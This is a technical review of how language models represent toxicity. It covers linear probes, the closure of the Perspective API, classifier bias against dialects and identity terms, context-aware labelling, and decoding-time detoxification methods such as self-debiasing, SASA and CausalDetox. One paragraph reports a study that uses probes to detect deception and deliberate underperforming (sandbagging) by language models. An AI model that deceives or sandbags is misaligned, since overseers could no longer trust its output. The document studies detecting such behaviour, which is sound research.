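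| Kind of prompt | Number | Share flagged as unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged toxic by the benchmark's moderation | 655 | 59–81% |
| Sounds harmful but judged safe | 1,319 | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instruction | 500 | 0–3% |

The probes hardly ever flagged ordinary instructions, so most of the safe prompts they got wrong were ones that looked alarming. Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem, because a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in the new set.

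The same experiment shows that a direction can give stable results across related models and still flag harmless prompts. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two later models trained from the original. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. This is possible because changes at right angles to a probe's direction don't affect its score. In the later models trained on a reasoning model's output, the probes still flagged 38–68% of the prompts that only sounded harmful.

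The two studies suggest that a direction captures whatever best separated its training examples. Probes trained on mismatched collections learned style and trigger words, while probes trained on matched prompts learned something better that only partly carried over. This casts doubt on most of the toxic directions described so far, because their training pairs set an insult against a blank, or slangy text against encyclopedic text, which wording alone can separate.

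### Tracing a toxicity probe

Comparing test scores gives only indirect evidence of what a probe detects. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced the feed-forward blocks of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with transcoders. A transcoder imitates a block's output using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable kind of text. This let the researchers trace which features raised a toxicity probe's score for a given prompt.

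Two features in the first layer accounted for most of the signal. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity and was active in about half the prompts. The other responds to strong swear words and slurs. At the first layer, only one attention block could have brought in information from other words, so these features probably reflect little more than the words themselves. Palit and colleagues call the toxicity circuit "lexically grounded". Their sentiment probe was harder to explain through individual features. They think this is because the mood of a film review depends on whole sentences, including metaphors and negations.

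This is the most direct evidence that a toxic direction tracks words, but the training data may explain it. The probe was trained on ParaDetox, which pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites. The two versions are meant to say the same thing in different words, so they seem to differ mainly in vocabulary rather than intent, although Palit and colleagues describe the pairs as separating toxic intent from surface keywords. A probe trained on such pairs should learn vocabulary even if the model also represents hostile intent elsewhere.

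The researchers also switched off the features that mattered only to the probe. Its average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the word the model was about to write never changed. Switching off the features that mattered only to the next word changed that word every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. In one of their examples, a sentence about a harassment report quotes something toxic and continues "The platform...", and the model may harmlessly predict "removed". What a model recognises in a text can therefore be largely separate from what it is about to write. However, the test covered only the next token, and Lee, Bai and colleagues did make GPT-2 less toxic by subtracting a probe's direction.

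Labels can also make a direction track words. Wehner and Fritz trained their toxicity probes on a model's replies to hostile comments, with labels based on a Detoxify classifier's scores. If that classifier overreacts to swear words, the probes will learn to do the same. Each probe was trained on its own 500 examples. All of them detected toxicity well, but their directions were not very similar. Toxicity may lie along many directions, or the directions may differ by chance because each probe had so few examples.

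### Directions that respond to context

The best evidence for the defenders comes from *Emo-H2A*, in which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot to change its expression as a language model spoke. For this they needed a direction for valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant something is. They built it from words alone, averaging the model's output vectors for 50 very pleasant words and for 50 very unpleasant words, then subtracting one average from the other.

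They tested this direction on 200 sets of three short texts, each with a sentence of context and a quotation. In the first text, something bad has happened and the quotation is sarcastic praise. In the second, something good has happened and the same words are sincere. The third combines the bad event with an openly negative remark. On a scale from −1 to 1, the sarcastic version scored 0.19 lower than the sincere one. The gap was 0.22 at the main positive word in the quotation, such as "well". Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results.

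So even a direction made from a word list can give the same words different scores in different contexts. This may be because the final layer's vectors determine which word comes next. After a passage about a disaster, the model assigns a higher probability to unpleasant words, and the direction's scores reflect this. By the same reasoning, a direction for swear words may measure how likely the model is to produce swearing next.

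But the result doesn't show that the direction detects sarcasm, because a direction that responded only to the mood of the first sentence would produce the same pattern. The sarcastic and openly negative texts both included the same bad event, and they differed by less than 0.15 in 81.5% of the sets, even though only the sarcastic text quoted praise. To rule out this explanation, the researchers would need to test texts in which sincere praise follows a bad event, such as a passenger thanking the staff for finding a hotel after a cancelled flight.

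A direction can also be unreliable because it responds to context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind found directions in Gemma 3 that separated true from false answers, and ethical from unethical ones, without a preceding conversation. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples, false answers scored as more factual than true ones, and scores along the ethics direction flipped too.

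Lampinen and colleagues next included opposite-day prompts in the training data to find a direction for truth that would still work under such prompts. The new direction still flipped during a replayed conversation about whether the model was conscious, but only for questions on that subject, and its scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction text clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect than a conversation.

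If toxic directions behave like this, they respond to context, but their meaning can change. Projection removal would still work if only the sign changed, because it removes both positive and negative components along the direction. Steering would not work reliably, and Lampinen and colleagues found that steering the model along the same direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation.

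A third possibility is that models represent a context-dependent concept along several directions. "Do you really believe that?" can be a real question or an expression of disbelief, depending on the exchange. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, to tell the two uses apart in posts from Twitter and Reddit. A probe trained on one site still worked on the other, with an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8. But when two probes ranked the same posts, often less than a fifth of the posts that either ranked at the top were ranked there by both. Some probes responded to a stance that ran through a long argument, and others to short, pointed questions.

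Wang, Sudhakar and Ji took transfer between corpora as evidence of a common toxic subspace. By the standard of Yao and colleagues, transfer could also succeed if there were several directions, each capturing a different part of the concept of toxicity.

A subspace that tracks meaning may exist even where ordinary probes miss it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe to recognise deception in role-playing scenarios and tested it on reports about insider trading, where its AUROC was 0.706. When they restricted the probe to the 13 of its training data's 100 main components that they had selected as most helpful on the new task, its AUROC rose to 0.929. The components the original probe weighted most heavily helped little and seemed to reflect details of the role-playing scenarios.

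Choosing the components relied on labels from the new task, so 0.929 is an upper bound on what to expect without them. When a language model chose 19 components without those labels, using descriptions of what each seemed to represent, the probe still reached 0.881. On a third task, in which a model deliberately underperforms, the same choice raised the AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.662.

The evidence suggests that the toxic directions found so far mostly track words. Circuit tracing supports this directly, and the training pairs, labels and word lists give good reason to expect it. The evidence that a direction could track meaning comes mainly from related concepts such as sentiment and deception. It makes a toxic direction that tracks meaning plausible, but nobody in these studies has found one.

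### A test that would decide

A decisive test would use identical final sentences whose toxicity depends entirely on what came before. It should also avoid the weakness of the sarcasm test, so the mood of the context must not give the answer away either. Both conditions hold in this small example, where someone replies to news about an exam:

| | "You must be so proud." | "What a pity." |
| --- | --- | --- |
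| "I failed my exam." | cruel | kind |
| "I passed my exam." | kind | cruel |

None of the words is offensive, each reply is cruel once and kind once, and so is each piece of news. Let s be the score that a toxic direction gives to the vector at the end of the reply, with higher scores meaning more toxic. The quantity to measure is

D = [s(failed, proud) − s(passed, proud)] − [s(failed, pity) − s(passed, pity)]

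If a direction depends only on the reply, both brackets are zero. If it adds the mood of the news to the mood of the reply, the brackets are equal, so D is again zero. If it tracks the cruelty, the first bracket is positive and the second is negative. Researchers would need hundreds of such squares on different subjects, and people to confirm which replies are cruel.

The direction has to come from other data, such as labelled news comments, because a probe trained on the squares could learn to solve them without showing anything about existing toxic directions. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) tested text classifiers on 60 pairs of dialogues with identical endings, and these pairs could supply some of the material.

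If a direction failed, a nonlinear classifier trained on some of the squares and tested on the others would help to explain why. If the classifier succeeded with the same vectors, they would contain the necessary information, but not along that direction. A new linear probe, trained on the same squares, could then show whether another direction works. If the nonlinear classifier also failed, the model might not have captured the meaning of the exchange, and researchers would have to repeat the test with a stronger model.

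## Measuring toxicity in context

Researchers need a toxicity score to test whether removing a direction has worked. Most of the experiments used Perspective or Detoxify, which score a text by itself and, like the directions, can miss polite contempt. A better measure would consider the conversation, the speaker or the forum's rules. Researchers are trying several ways to do this while the field's standard tool is disappearing.

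### What reliance on Perspective cost

Jigsaw stopped accepting new users for Perspective in February 2026 and will close it on December 31. Jigsaw says demand for this kind of standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no direct help with switching to another. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques. Of the rest, 83 compared Perspective with other detectors, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

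Jigsaw retrained Perspective's model from time to time without giving users version numbers or a list of changes. Retraining was justified because slurs and coded language change, but it meant that scores from different years were no longer comparable. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored Real Toxicity Prompts, which is used in many tests of toxic subspaces. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to nontoxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark. A new model could therefore look less toxic than an old one just because it was tested later.

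Researchers also used Perspective to label data, filter training text and evaluate the finished models. Suppose it wrongly scores a friendly phrase as an insult. A developer who filters training text with Perspective will remove many of the pages that contain the phrase, so the model will rarely write it. The model will then score well on Perspective, and nobody will notice the error unless they evaluate the model another way. A classifier trained on Perspective's labels and tested against them has a similar problem, because copying Perspective's errors raises its score.

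The score itself is hard to interpret. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised it against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 70% of the comments with a score of 0.7 in such a collection really are toxic. On a site where only 8% of all comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, Bayes' rule gives these odds for a comment with the same score:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.08 / 0.92) = 0.203

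That is a probability of only 17%, assuming the site's toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the balanced collection. Many studies nevertheless treated every text scoring above some cut-off, such as 0.7, as toxic, often without reporting the cut-off.

Perspective did not take context into account, and it scored only the first 501 characters of its input. Researchers who put a long parent post in front of a reply risked pushing the reply past the limit.

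Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can compare later tools with Perspective. They want its successor to accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and to report when this is missing. Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, but according to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

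### False alarms on groups and dialects

Jigsaw's own researchers were among the first to document the errors a detector makes when it scores text without its context. Dixon and colleagues reported in 2018 that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received toxic scores just for naming an identity. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found a related bias against African American English, with detectors rating tweets by Black authors as more toxic than tweets by white authors.

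Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, attribute the dialect errors partly to the training labels, because human raters also tend to perceive African American English as toxic. A greeting that is friendly between two Black friends may look abusive to a rater who doesn't know who is speaking to whom, and a classifier trained on that rater's labels learns the same mistake.

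Xia and her co-authors tried to correct this with adversarial training. They trained a second classifier to predict a text's dialect from the hate speech classifier's internal vectors, and trained the hate speech classifier to make that prediction harder while still detecting hate speech. They report far fewer false alarms on African American English and little loss of accuracy.

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used 86,000 tweets from the collection that Menini and colleagues later had people rate in context. An ordinary classifier agreed with 94.2% of the labels, but it flagged many tweets that the raters had called harmless: 10.2% of those with neutral identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim", 64.7% of those with swear words and 85.7% of those with slurs or other possibly offensive names for minorities. The last figure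 rests on at most 14 harmless tweets, a limit implied by the classifier's high F1 score on the 553 tweets with such words.

One remedy trains the main classifier alongside a crude one that only counts suspicious words, so that the main classifier relies less on those words. Researchers then discard the crude one. When the crude classifier counted swear words, false alarms on swearing fell substantially, but overall accuracy dropped to 89.7% and false alarms on neutral identity terms rose to 14.0%.

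A second remedy is to train the classifier only on the third of the tweets that are hardest to classify or most ambiguous. This preserved accuracy and reduced false alarms on identity terms, but did little to reduce them on swearing. Even among the hardest tweets, the correlation between swearing and a toxic label was 0.58, compared with 0.67 in the full collection.

The labels are probably a large part of the problem, because the original raters saw neither the conversation nor the author's profile. When Menini and colleagues showed people the conversation, the association between swearing and abuse fell by half. A classifier that learned to ignore harmless swearing would lose accuracy on the original labels even if its judgements were better.

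Zhou and colleagues therefore tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3 translate tweets from African American English into the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier found the translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. A model trained on the new labels was less biased against the dialect and against Black authors than the debiased models were. The researchers present this only as a proof of concept. A translation can soften a real insult, and the classifier that judges it is also biased.

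### Debiasing the word vectors

Researchers have also used projection removal to try to correct unfair detectors. In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied two versions of Bolukbasi and colleagues' method to word2vec, FastText and GloVe word vectors. The hard version neutralises and equalises, as in the original method. The soft version shrinks the component in the identity subspace without removing it. The researchers then trained a small neural network on each set of vectors to detect hate speech, keeping the vectors fixed.

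The vectors themselves improved on some measures. On a scale where 0 means no stereotyped analogies, FastText's score for gender fell from 0.53 to 0.22 with either version. But the soft version slightly raised word2vec's score for race, from 0.49 to 0.51.

The detectors hardly benefited, because most of them had not flagged harmless tweets by women or non-white authors more often than other harmless tweets to begin with. Sun and colleagues write that hard debiasing reduced false alarms for women relative to men, but two of the three coefficients they report indicate the opposite.

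The study also tested whether the detectors missed hate speech against particular groups. With word2vec, both debiased versions made the detector significantly more likely to miss hate speech aimed at women (p = 0.041 and 0.042). These were the only significant changes in 18 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one, so they are weak evidence of harm. The study gives no good reason to think that debiasing word vectors makes a hate speech detector fairer.

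### Reading the whole thread

A more direct approach is to give both raters and models the conversation. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) does this with Reddit threads about major events such as the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The dataset has about 125,000 training comments and just under 3,000 test comments in English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch. Three fluent speakers labelled each test comment, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, labelled the training comments.

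Threads can run to dozens of comments, too many for a rater to read each time. The researchers therefore cut them into chains in which each comment answers the previous one, preferably about five comments long. Raters saw the original post and one chain, with one comment highlighted, and answered questions in a fixed order:

1. Might somebody perceive the comment as toxic?
2. Is it a reasoned reply that offers a different view?
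3. Is it toxic only because of rude words?
4. If not, what toxic claim does it make or imply?

They then recorded whom the claim was about, whether it concerned that person's or group's situation, qualities or behaviour, and whether it was positive or negative. They also judged how strongly the author, the general public and an expert would believe it.

These details help identify toxicity that a search for negative statements would miss. "White people invented civilization" is a positive statement about a group, but it counts as toxic in this scheme because it implies that other people are inferior and because an expert would not believe it.

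The raters often disagreed even when they could see the thread. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.42 across the six languages for whether a comment was potentially toxic and 0.19 for sarcasm. Some of the disagreement was only apparent, because a comment can imply several things and each rater described just one. When the researchers reviewed 47 English comments with the raters, the raters accepted many of the differing answers as equally correct or as reasonable readings.

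These are average F1 scores for two models that read the threads. "Guessing" means choosing answers at random in proportion to how common they are.

| Question | GPT-4o | XLM-RoBERTa | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Potentially toxic? | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Reasoned reply with another view? | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Toxic only because of rude words? | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Has a toxic implication? | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

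XLM-RoBERTa is a much smaller model that learned from GPT-4o's labels. Both models detected toxicity much better than chance, but were barely better than chance at recognising reasoned replies, the category that includes most counterspeech. GPT-4o was also poor at explaining its verdicts. For the 47 English comments, its description of what the comment implied matched at least one rater's exactly in 10 cases and closely in 13. It found no implication in 14 cases and a different one in the remaining 10.

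The test may overstate how well GPT-4o detects toxicity. Schouten and colleagues had used GPT-4o to select the roughly 10% of chains that seemed to contain hate speech and had discarded the rest, so the test contains no chains whose toxicity GPT-4o missed completely. They also gave both models the thread every time, so the scores don't show how much the thread helped. Current models are much stronger and might do better.

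### Applying a written policy

A thread can show what an author was doing, but it usually doesn't contain the forum's rules. Some newer classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take the rules as input. A moderator writes a policy in ordinary language, and the classifier checks whether a comment breaks it. The moderator can change the standard by editing the policy, without collecting new labels or retraining the model.

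Giving a classifier a written policy is a practical way to settle whose standards count, because somebody has to write them down. Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves the definition of toxicity to whoever writes the policy, and that people track changes to policies no better than Jigsaw tracked changes to Perspective. Two studies could use the same classifier with different policies and both report "toxicity" while measuring different things.

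A classifier may also fail to follow the policy it receives, as Sadhu and colleagues found with fast detectors and data-protection rules. But GPT-4 flagged less counterspeech when it was given an explanation of use and mention, which was in effect a short policy.

### One comment judged three ways

One of the ToxiREX threads shows how the methods can differ. It follows a news story about Ukrainians who marched in the Pride parade in Warsaw. Poland had taken in many Ukrainian refugees. User A asks why they are protesting in a country that isn't theirs, and User B replies that they may think human rights are for everyone. A then asks what right a foreigner has to tell another country how to run itself. B asks in reply, if you let me into your house and "I saw you raping your sister", should I keep quiet because it's your house and your sister?

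A text-only classifier receives only B's last comment, without what B is replying to. The comment mentions rape and incest and uses the word "you". Words like these are common in abuse, so the classifier might well return a high score, perhaps 0.8 (an invented figure).

Someone who reads the thread can see that B is making an analogy. The house stands for Poland, the guest for the Ukrainians, and the assault for the mistreatment of gay people. B is arguing that a guest may object to a serious wrong, not accusing A of rape. The ToxiREX raters classed the comment as counterspeech. Without A's question, a reader could tell that the example was hypothetical but not that the house stood for a country.

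Whether the comment should stay depends on the forum. If a political forum bans insults and accusations against other users but allows hypothetical examples, a classifier that applies this policy correctly will keep the comment. A support group for survivors of sexual violence might ban all descriptions of assault, including hypothetical ones. The same classifier should then remove the comment, even if the moderators of both forums agree about what B meant.

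### New words and tone of voice

Sometimes the context a model lacks is common knowledge. In Chinese internet slang, "Android" has become an insult for people the speaker considers poor or low-class, in contrast to "Apple" people. A model that has only seen "Android" as the name of an operating system will miss the insult, and the rest of the thread may not explain it.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, let the classifier look such words up. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,595 examples. It learned to pick out a possibly new term, search the web for it and judge the sentence in the light of the results. The test had 490 toxic sentences with new coinages and 134 harmless ones. These are the shares of the toxic sentences that each system caught:

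| System | Toxic sentences caught |
| --- | --- |
| Perspective | 5.9% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with training and search | 92.9% |

For terms that the researchers classed as unknown to Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 52.4% to 94.1%. Going by the published rates, the trained system wrongly flagged two of the 134 harmless sentences. It beat Gemini, a more capable model that the researchers only prompted, by about five sentences.

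The test also favours web search. Cui and colleagues built their list of toxic coinages by checking whether Google results supported a toxic meaning, so a later search was likely to find that meaning again. A search might find nothing about slang from a private chat group.

A speaker's tone of voice is another kind of context, and a transcript loses it. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, tested four detectors on 1,954 English and Spanish recordings. The fairest comparison is between two versions of the MuTox classifier, both trained on speech and text. In the test, one received the recording and the other only an automatic transcript. When a speaker mentioned a demographic group, the false alarm rate fell for the version with audio and rose for the version without it.

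The version with audio flagged none of the recordings that human raters could not classify as toxic or harmless. Detoxify, which read only the transcripts, also flagged none, so audio isn't the only way to avoid these errors. The version with audio had the lowest F1 score of the four detectors, and it may avoid these errors partly because it flags too little. Raters found mistakes in 21% of the transcripts, but correcting them hardly changed the false alarms on group mentions, so transcription errors were not the main cause of the bias.

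### The same last line in two conversations

A classifier given more context may not use it well. *Calling the Bluff* includes a small test of this, with 60 pairs of dialogues in Chinese and English. Both dialogues in a pair end with the same line, but the earlier lines report or oppose something harmful in one and endorse it or recruit people for it in the other. A classifier that ignores the earlier lines must give both dialogues the same verdict, so it can't get both right.

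The researchers tested seven saved versions of a small classifier with the full dialogues. None judged both dialogues correctly in more than two of the 60 pairs (3.3%). The published error rates also show how the classifiers failed. For the version that got two pairs right, they imply the following:

| Verdicts | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Both correct | 2 |
| Both dialogues called harmless | 25 |
| Both dialogues called harmful | 21 |
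| Both wrong | 12 |

The earlier lines therefore changed the verdict in only 14 pairs, and in 12 of those the classifier labelled the two dialogues the wrong way round. The other six versions reversed between five and ten pairs each and got at most one pair right. Perhaps people who oppose something harmful name it more openly than people who recruit for it, and the classifiers reacted to the alarming words.

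Comparable versions of the classifiers had F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.91 at naming the type of harm in ordinary test dialogues, so a classifier can score well on a standard test and still fail in this way. But the researchers call the paired test exploratory. They wrote the dialogues and assigned the labels themselves, without independent review, and many pairs share wording. The classifiers were also small, and their training covered subjects such as gambling and self-harm as well as abuse. The results are weak evidence of how the best current language models would do.

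### Language models as raters

Perspective is closing, so many researchers will instead ask a general language model to label comments. Yue and Vance tested seven such models on Civil Comments and found that all of them flagged comments containing "you" too often. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, labelled 22% of 1.25 million comments as toxic, while a majority of human raters labelled 7.6% as toxic.

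Among comments that most raters had called nontoxic, Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without a second-person word such as "you" or "your", and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same groups. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article", but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". User B's question about the house has six second-person words, and such a model is likely to misjudge comments like it.

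This bias can distort conclusions about whole conversations, because people say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering each other. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply when measured with the human labels, but rises by 0.93 points with Haiku's.

A simple example from Yue and Vance shows how this can happen. Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic at every depth d. A model catches 80% of them, but it also flags 5% of the harmless comments at the top of a thread and one percentage point more at each level below. The share of comments it flags is

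0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × (0.05 + 0.01d) = 0.125 + 0.009d

Toxicity then seems to rise by 0.9 points per level although it is constant. If the thread's comments are spread evenly over seven levels, the model agrees with the true labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 (on the same scale as Fleiss's), which researchers might accept. Yue and Vance also prove that even a model with a kappa of 0.9 on the real news comments could produce an estimate anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65, depending on which comments it mislabels.

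Changing "you" to "they" and making similar substitutions throughout a 5% sample removed 67% of Haiku's distortion, so the word itself causes much of it. Among replies, the distortion grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level when Haiku also read the parent post, even though the parent shows that "you" is just the person being answered. Most of the distortion that remained after the substitutions came from exchanges in which both comments addressed someone, so Haiku may have been reacting to the back-and-forth of an argument.

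Unlike Haiku, human raters who saw the parent comment called far fewer replies toxic than the original raters did, according to Yue and Vance's reanalysis of the replies that Xenos and colleagues had re-rated. There is no sign that Haiku flagged more replies because of something people also notice when they see the conversation.

The solution that Yue and Vance propose is to keep the language model and have people correct it on a sample. In its simplest form, for the share of toxic comments among N comments, the estimate is

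(1/N) × [Σ pᵢ + Σ (zᵢ − pᵢ)/πᵢ]

The first sum covers all the comments, and pᵢ is the predicted chance that comment i is toxic. The second covers only the comments that people labelled, where zᵢ is 1 if they called the comment toxic and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the known chance that the comment would be in the sample. If the predictions are too high for comments with "you", the second sum is negative on average and cancels the error. The full method of Yue and Vance applies the same idea to trends, such as how toxicity changes with reply depth, and 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise that appeared in Haiku's output.

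The correction makes the estimate agree with the human labels, whatever those labels measure. The original Civil Comments raters saw each comment alone, so an estimate based on their labels measures how toxic comments look out of context. To measure toxicity in context, researchers would have to show raters the sampled comments with their threads.

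## Reducing toxicity in context

GLOSS and ProFS edit a language model once, and the edit then affects everything the model writes. Other methods adjust the correction to the text, but most still define toxicity using labels or scores that don't take the situation into account.

### Self-debiasing

In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) described an early method that needs no toxic direction. They found that large language models could often recognise toxic text when asked about it. Across six kinds of objectionable language, the largest GPT-2 model's answers matched Perspective's labels 72.7% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, and 50% for guessing.

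Self-debiasing uses this ability while the model writes. The model computes the probability p(w) of each possible next word w as usual. It then computes a second probability, q(w), for the same text with an introduction such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language". The difference is

Δ(w) = p(w) − q(w)

If the introduction makes a word more likely, Δ is negative, and the method multiplies p(w) by e^(λΔ), where λ sets the strength. It leaves other words unchanged, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose "idiot" has a probability of 0.2 without the introduction and 0.5 with it, and no other word becomes more likely. With λ = 10, the method multiplies 0.2 by e⁻³, or about 0.05, and after rescaling, "idiot" has a probability of about 0.01.

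One reason to describe bad text, rather than ask for text that is not bad, is that models at the time often misunderstood "not". Schick and colleagues also point out that people rarely say a text is not racist unless it has something to do with race, so introducing a text that way could lead the model towards the subject.

Schick and colleagues tested their method on the largest GPT-2 with 1,225 challenge prompts. Perspective classified 61.1% of the ordinary continuations as toxic, compared with 45.7% at λ = 10 and 29.5% at λ = 100. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 17.6 at λ = 10 and to 21.4 at λ = 100. Banning 403 words lowered the toxic share to 44.5%, so λ = 10 did no better than a blocklist. For 100 of the prompts, human raters judged 39.0% of the ordinary continuations toxic and 19.7% of those written at λ = 100. They also found the λ = 100 continuations slightly more fluent.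 The researchers did not compare their method with a fixed direction.

If the prompt contains a conversation, both probabilities depend on it, so self-debiasing can respond to more than the last few words. But it only measures whether a word fits a description of toxic text, and a quoted insult may fit that description just as well as a sincere one.

In one of the printed examples, the prompt quotes a threat from a police report. GPT-2 repeats "I'm going to kill you", and self-debiasing with λ = 10 doesn't change the output. That might be the right result for a quotation, but it probably happens because the text is repetitive, not because the method detected a quotation. Once the model has started repeating a sentence, the next word is almost certain with or without the introduction. If the word's probability is p = 0.97 without the introduction and q = 0.99 with it, the method multiplies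 p by only 0.82. Self-debiasing would probably leave a repetitive threat against the user unchanged too.

The method also takes a fair amount of computation. The researchers used six descriptions at once, so the model had to compute seven sets of probabilities for every word.

### SASA's fixed boundary

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, use the model's own contextual embeddings. Their method, SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), learns a toxic and a nontoxic "subspace" from two million Civil Comments. They ran each comment through the model and kept the vector at its last token. If μ₁ is the average nontoxic vector, μ₂ the average toxic one and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors spread around their averages, then

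w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

define a flat boundary through the midpoint b. The margin of a text with vector g is its distance from this boundary:

m = w·(g − b)/‖w‖

A positive margin puts the text on the nontoxic side. The two "subspaces" are therefore the two sides of one boundary, and SASA doesn't project anything out. The boundary stays fixed after training, but SASA recomputes the vector g for each likely next word, added to the text so far.

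SASA converts the margins of the candidate words into shares π that add up to 1, and multiplies each word's probability by e^(βπ). Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.6 and a margin of −1, and a harmless word has a probability of 0.4 and a margin of +1. Their shares are 0.12 and 0.88. With β = 2, SASA multiplies the insult's probability by 1.27 and the harmless word's by 5.82. After rescaling, the insult's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.25.

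Ko and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to generate 25 continuations of each challenge prompt, then averaged the highest Perspective score for each prompt. SASA lowered this average from 0.87 to 0.426. It also raised perplexity, measured by how well a larger Llama model predicted the continuations, from 5.28 to 7.20, and generation time from 2.9 to 3.1 hours.

The main comparison was with reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which uses a separately trained model to score candidate words. RAD scored 0.481 at a perplexity of 7.33 and took 5.6 hours. On GPT-2 Large, SASA scored 0.267 and self-debiasing 0.380 at similar perplexity. None of these comparisons includes a method that uses the same direction for every input.

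SASA's success depends on how the model picks words. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested it at a low temperature, where the model nearly always picks its most likely word. On Llama-3.1-8B, even the strongest version lowered the average highest score only from 0.572 to 0.546, and perplexity rose from 3.54 to 6.42. They explain that SASA's adjustments are too small to matter when one word has almost all the probability. At a higher temperature, SASA cut GPT-2 Large's score from 0.912 to 0.448.

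The vector g depends on the whole prompt, so SASA can also respond to earlier conversation. But SASA learned its boundary from comments without their threads, and Ko and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its score was above 0. By that rule 30% of the comments were toxic, compared with only about 8% by the usual labels.

Ko and colleagues give four "failure" cases for SASA, continuations that Perspective still scored as toxic. Three of them quote or report somebody's words. In one, a man named Homme apologises for having been a "total douchebag", and in another, a gang shouts abuse at the police. The researchers say it is debatable whether the apology is toxic, but suggest that a word filter could prevent such cases. Adding one lowered Llama-2's toxicity score from 0.426 to 0.178 and raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. The filter would also stop the model from reporting the apology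 accurately. Four examples do not establish how SASA handles quotation, but in these three an accurate report would count as a failure.

### A direction from similar examples

The method of Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, changes the direction itself from one input to the next. It works on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block:

1. Take pairs of toxic sentences and nontoxic rewrites, and record each head's output for both.
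2. Rank the heads by an estimate of how far toxicity depends on them, and keep the best, 36 in Llama-3-8B. The estimate is meant to reflect the chance that a text would be toxic with some feature of the head's output and nontoxic without it.
3. For a new input, find the most similar stored examples. Average their differences, nontoxic minus toxic, giving more weight to closer examples.
4. Shrink this local average towards the average over all examples: v = (1 − λ)v_local + λv_global.
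5. Add a multiple of v to the head's output.

(The paper's plus and minus signs are inconsistent, but the added vector has to point from toxic to nontoxic.)

Suppose that a head's output has two coordinates, the first for coarse wording and the second for contempt towards a group. A new input has the vector (3, 1), and the method finds two similar examples:

| | Toxic | Nontoxic | Difference | Weight |
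| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (−2, 0) | 0.75 |
| Example 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | 0.25 |

The local average is 0.75 × (−2, 0) + 0.25 × (0, −2) = (−1.5, −0.5). If the global average is (−0.5, −1.5) and λ = 0.25, then

v = 0.75 × (−1.5, −0.5) + 0.25 × (−0.5, −1.5) = (−1.25, −0.75)

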